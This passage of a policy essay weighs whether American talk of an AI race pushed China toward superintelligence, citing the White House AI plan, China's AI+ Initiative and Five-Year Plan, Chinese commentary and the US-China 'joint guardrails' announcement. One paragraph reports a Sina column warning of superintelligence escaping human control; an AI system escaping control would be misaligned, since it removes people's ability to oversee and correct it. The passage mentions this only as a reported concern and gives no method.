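The third and fourth steps of the prophecy are the ones that need evidence. The best evidence would be a Chinese document, or an official's account, that gives an American statement as the reason for a decision. The next best would be a policy change that came soon after an American announcement and moved China towards superintelligence, such as a secret project with a large share of the country's chips. The change would also have to be one that Chinese leaders were unlikely to make for other reasons, such as the success of ChatGPT or the shortage of chips.

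As of December 2026 there is no public evidence of that kind. The closest thing to a test came in the summer of 2025. In July the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI". A month later China published the AI+ Initiative, which doesn't mention AGI. Chinese officials must have written most of it before July, so it can't show how they reacted to the White House plan. But the Commission had made its recommendation nine months before the Initiative came out, which gave them plenty of time to react to it. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 did mention general AI. We would expect that if the prophecy were right, but Chinese scientists' growing interest in the subject would explain it just as well.

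Chinese writers who do credit America with changing China's course mostly talk about chips. In *The Stronger AI Gets, What Do We Need More?* (2026), published in the Party magazine Red Flag Manuscripts, Yang Jianlei argues that outside pressure often stimulates innovation, and that a foreign blockade combined with enormous demand at home could free China from the Western habit of piling up computing power. The blockade was an American action rather than an argument, but the two are hard to separate because American officials justified the export controls partly by talking about a race. Still, if Yang is right, the controls pushed China towards efficiency and self-reliance, which isn't the same as a race to superintelligence.

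"Situational Awareness" has reached China. In August 2026, *Human Existential Risk and Frontier AI Research* (Yu, 2026), a column on the news site Sina, presented its forecasts to Chinese readers. Yu described the beginnings of a technological contest between nations, but wrote mainly about the danger of superintelligence escaping human control, and complained that safety is lagging badly. At least one Chinese reader, then, took the essays more as a warning to humanity than as a call to compete.

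There is slightly better evidence that race talk has hurt people in China who want more safety. Samm Sacks was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House plan came out, and Transformer reports that a Chinese participant complained that its opening line made things very hard for those in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is one anonymous remark, reported second-hand, but it describes a plausible kind of harm that wouldn't show up in a Five-Year Plan. Officials who might have listened to a colleague's worries about alignment can answer that the Americans aren't slowing down.

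Even so, two years of race talk didn't stop the two governments from negotiating. After their September summit, they agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue. On 20 November 2026, a day after another meeting with Xi, Trump announced that they had agreed to adopt "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short published record of the meeting adds little detail, as Thibodeau notes. Neither government has said whether the guardrails will relate to alignment.
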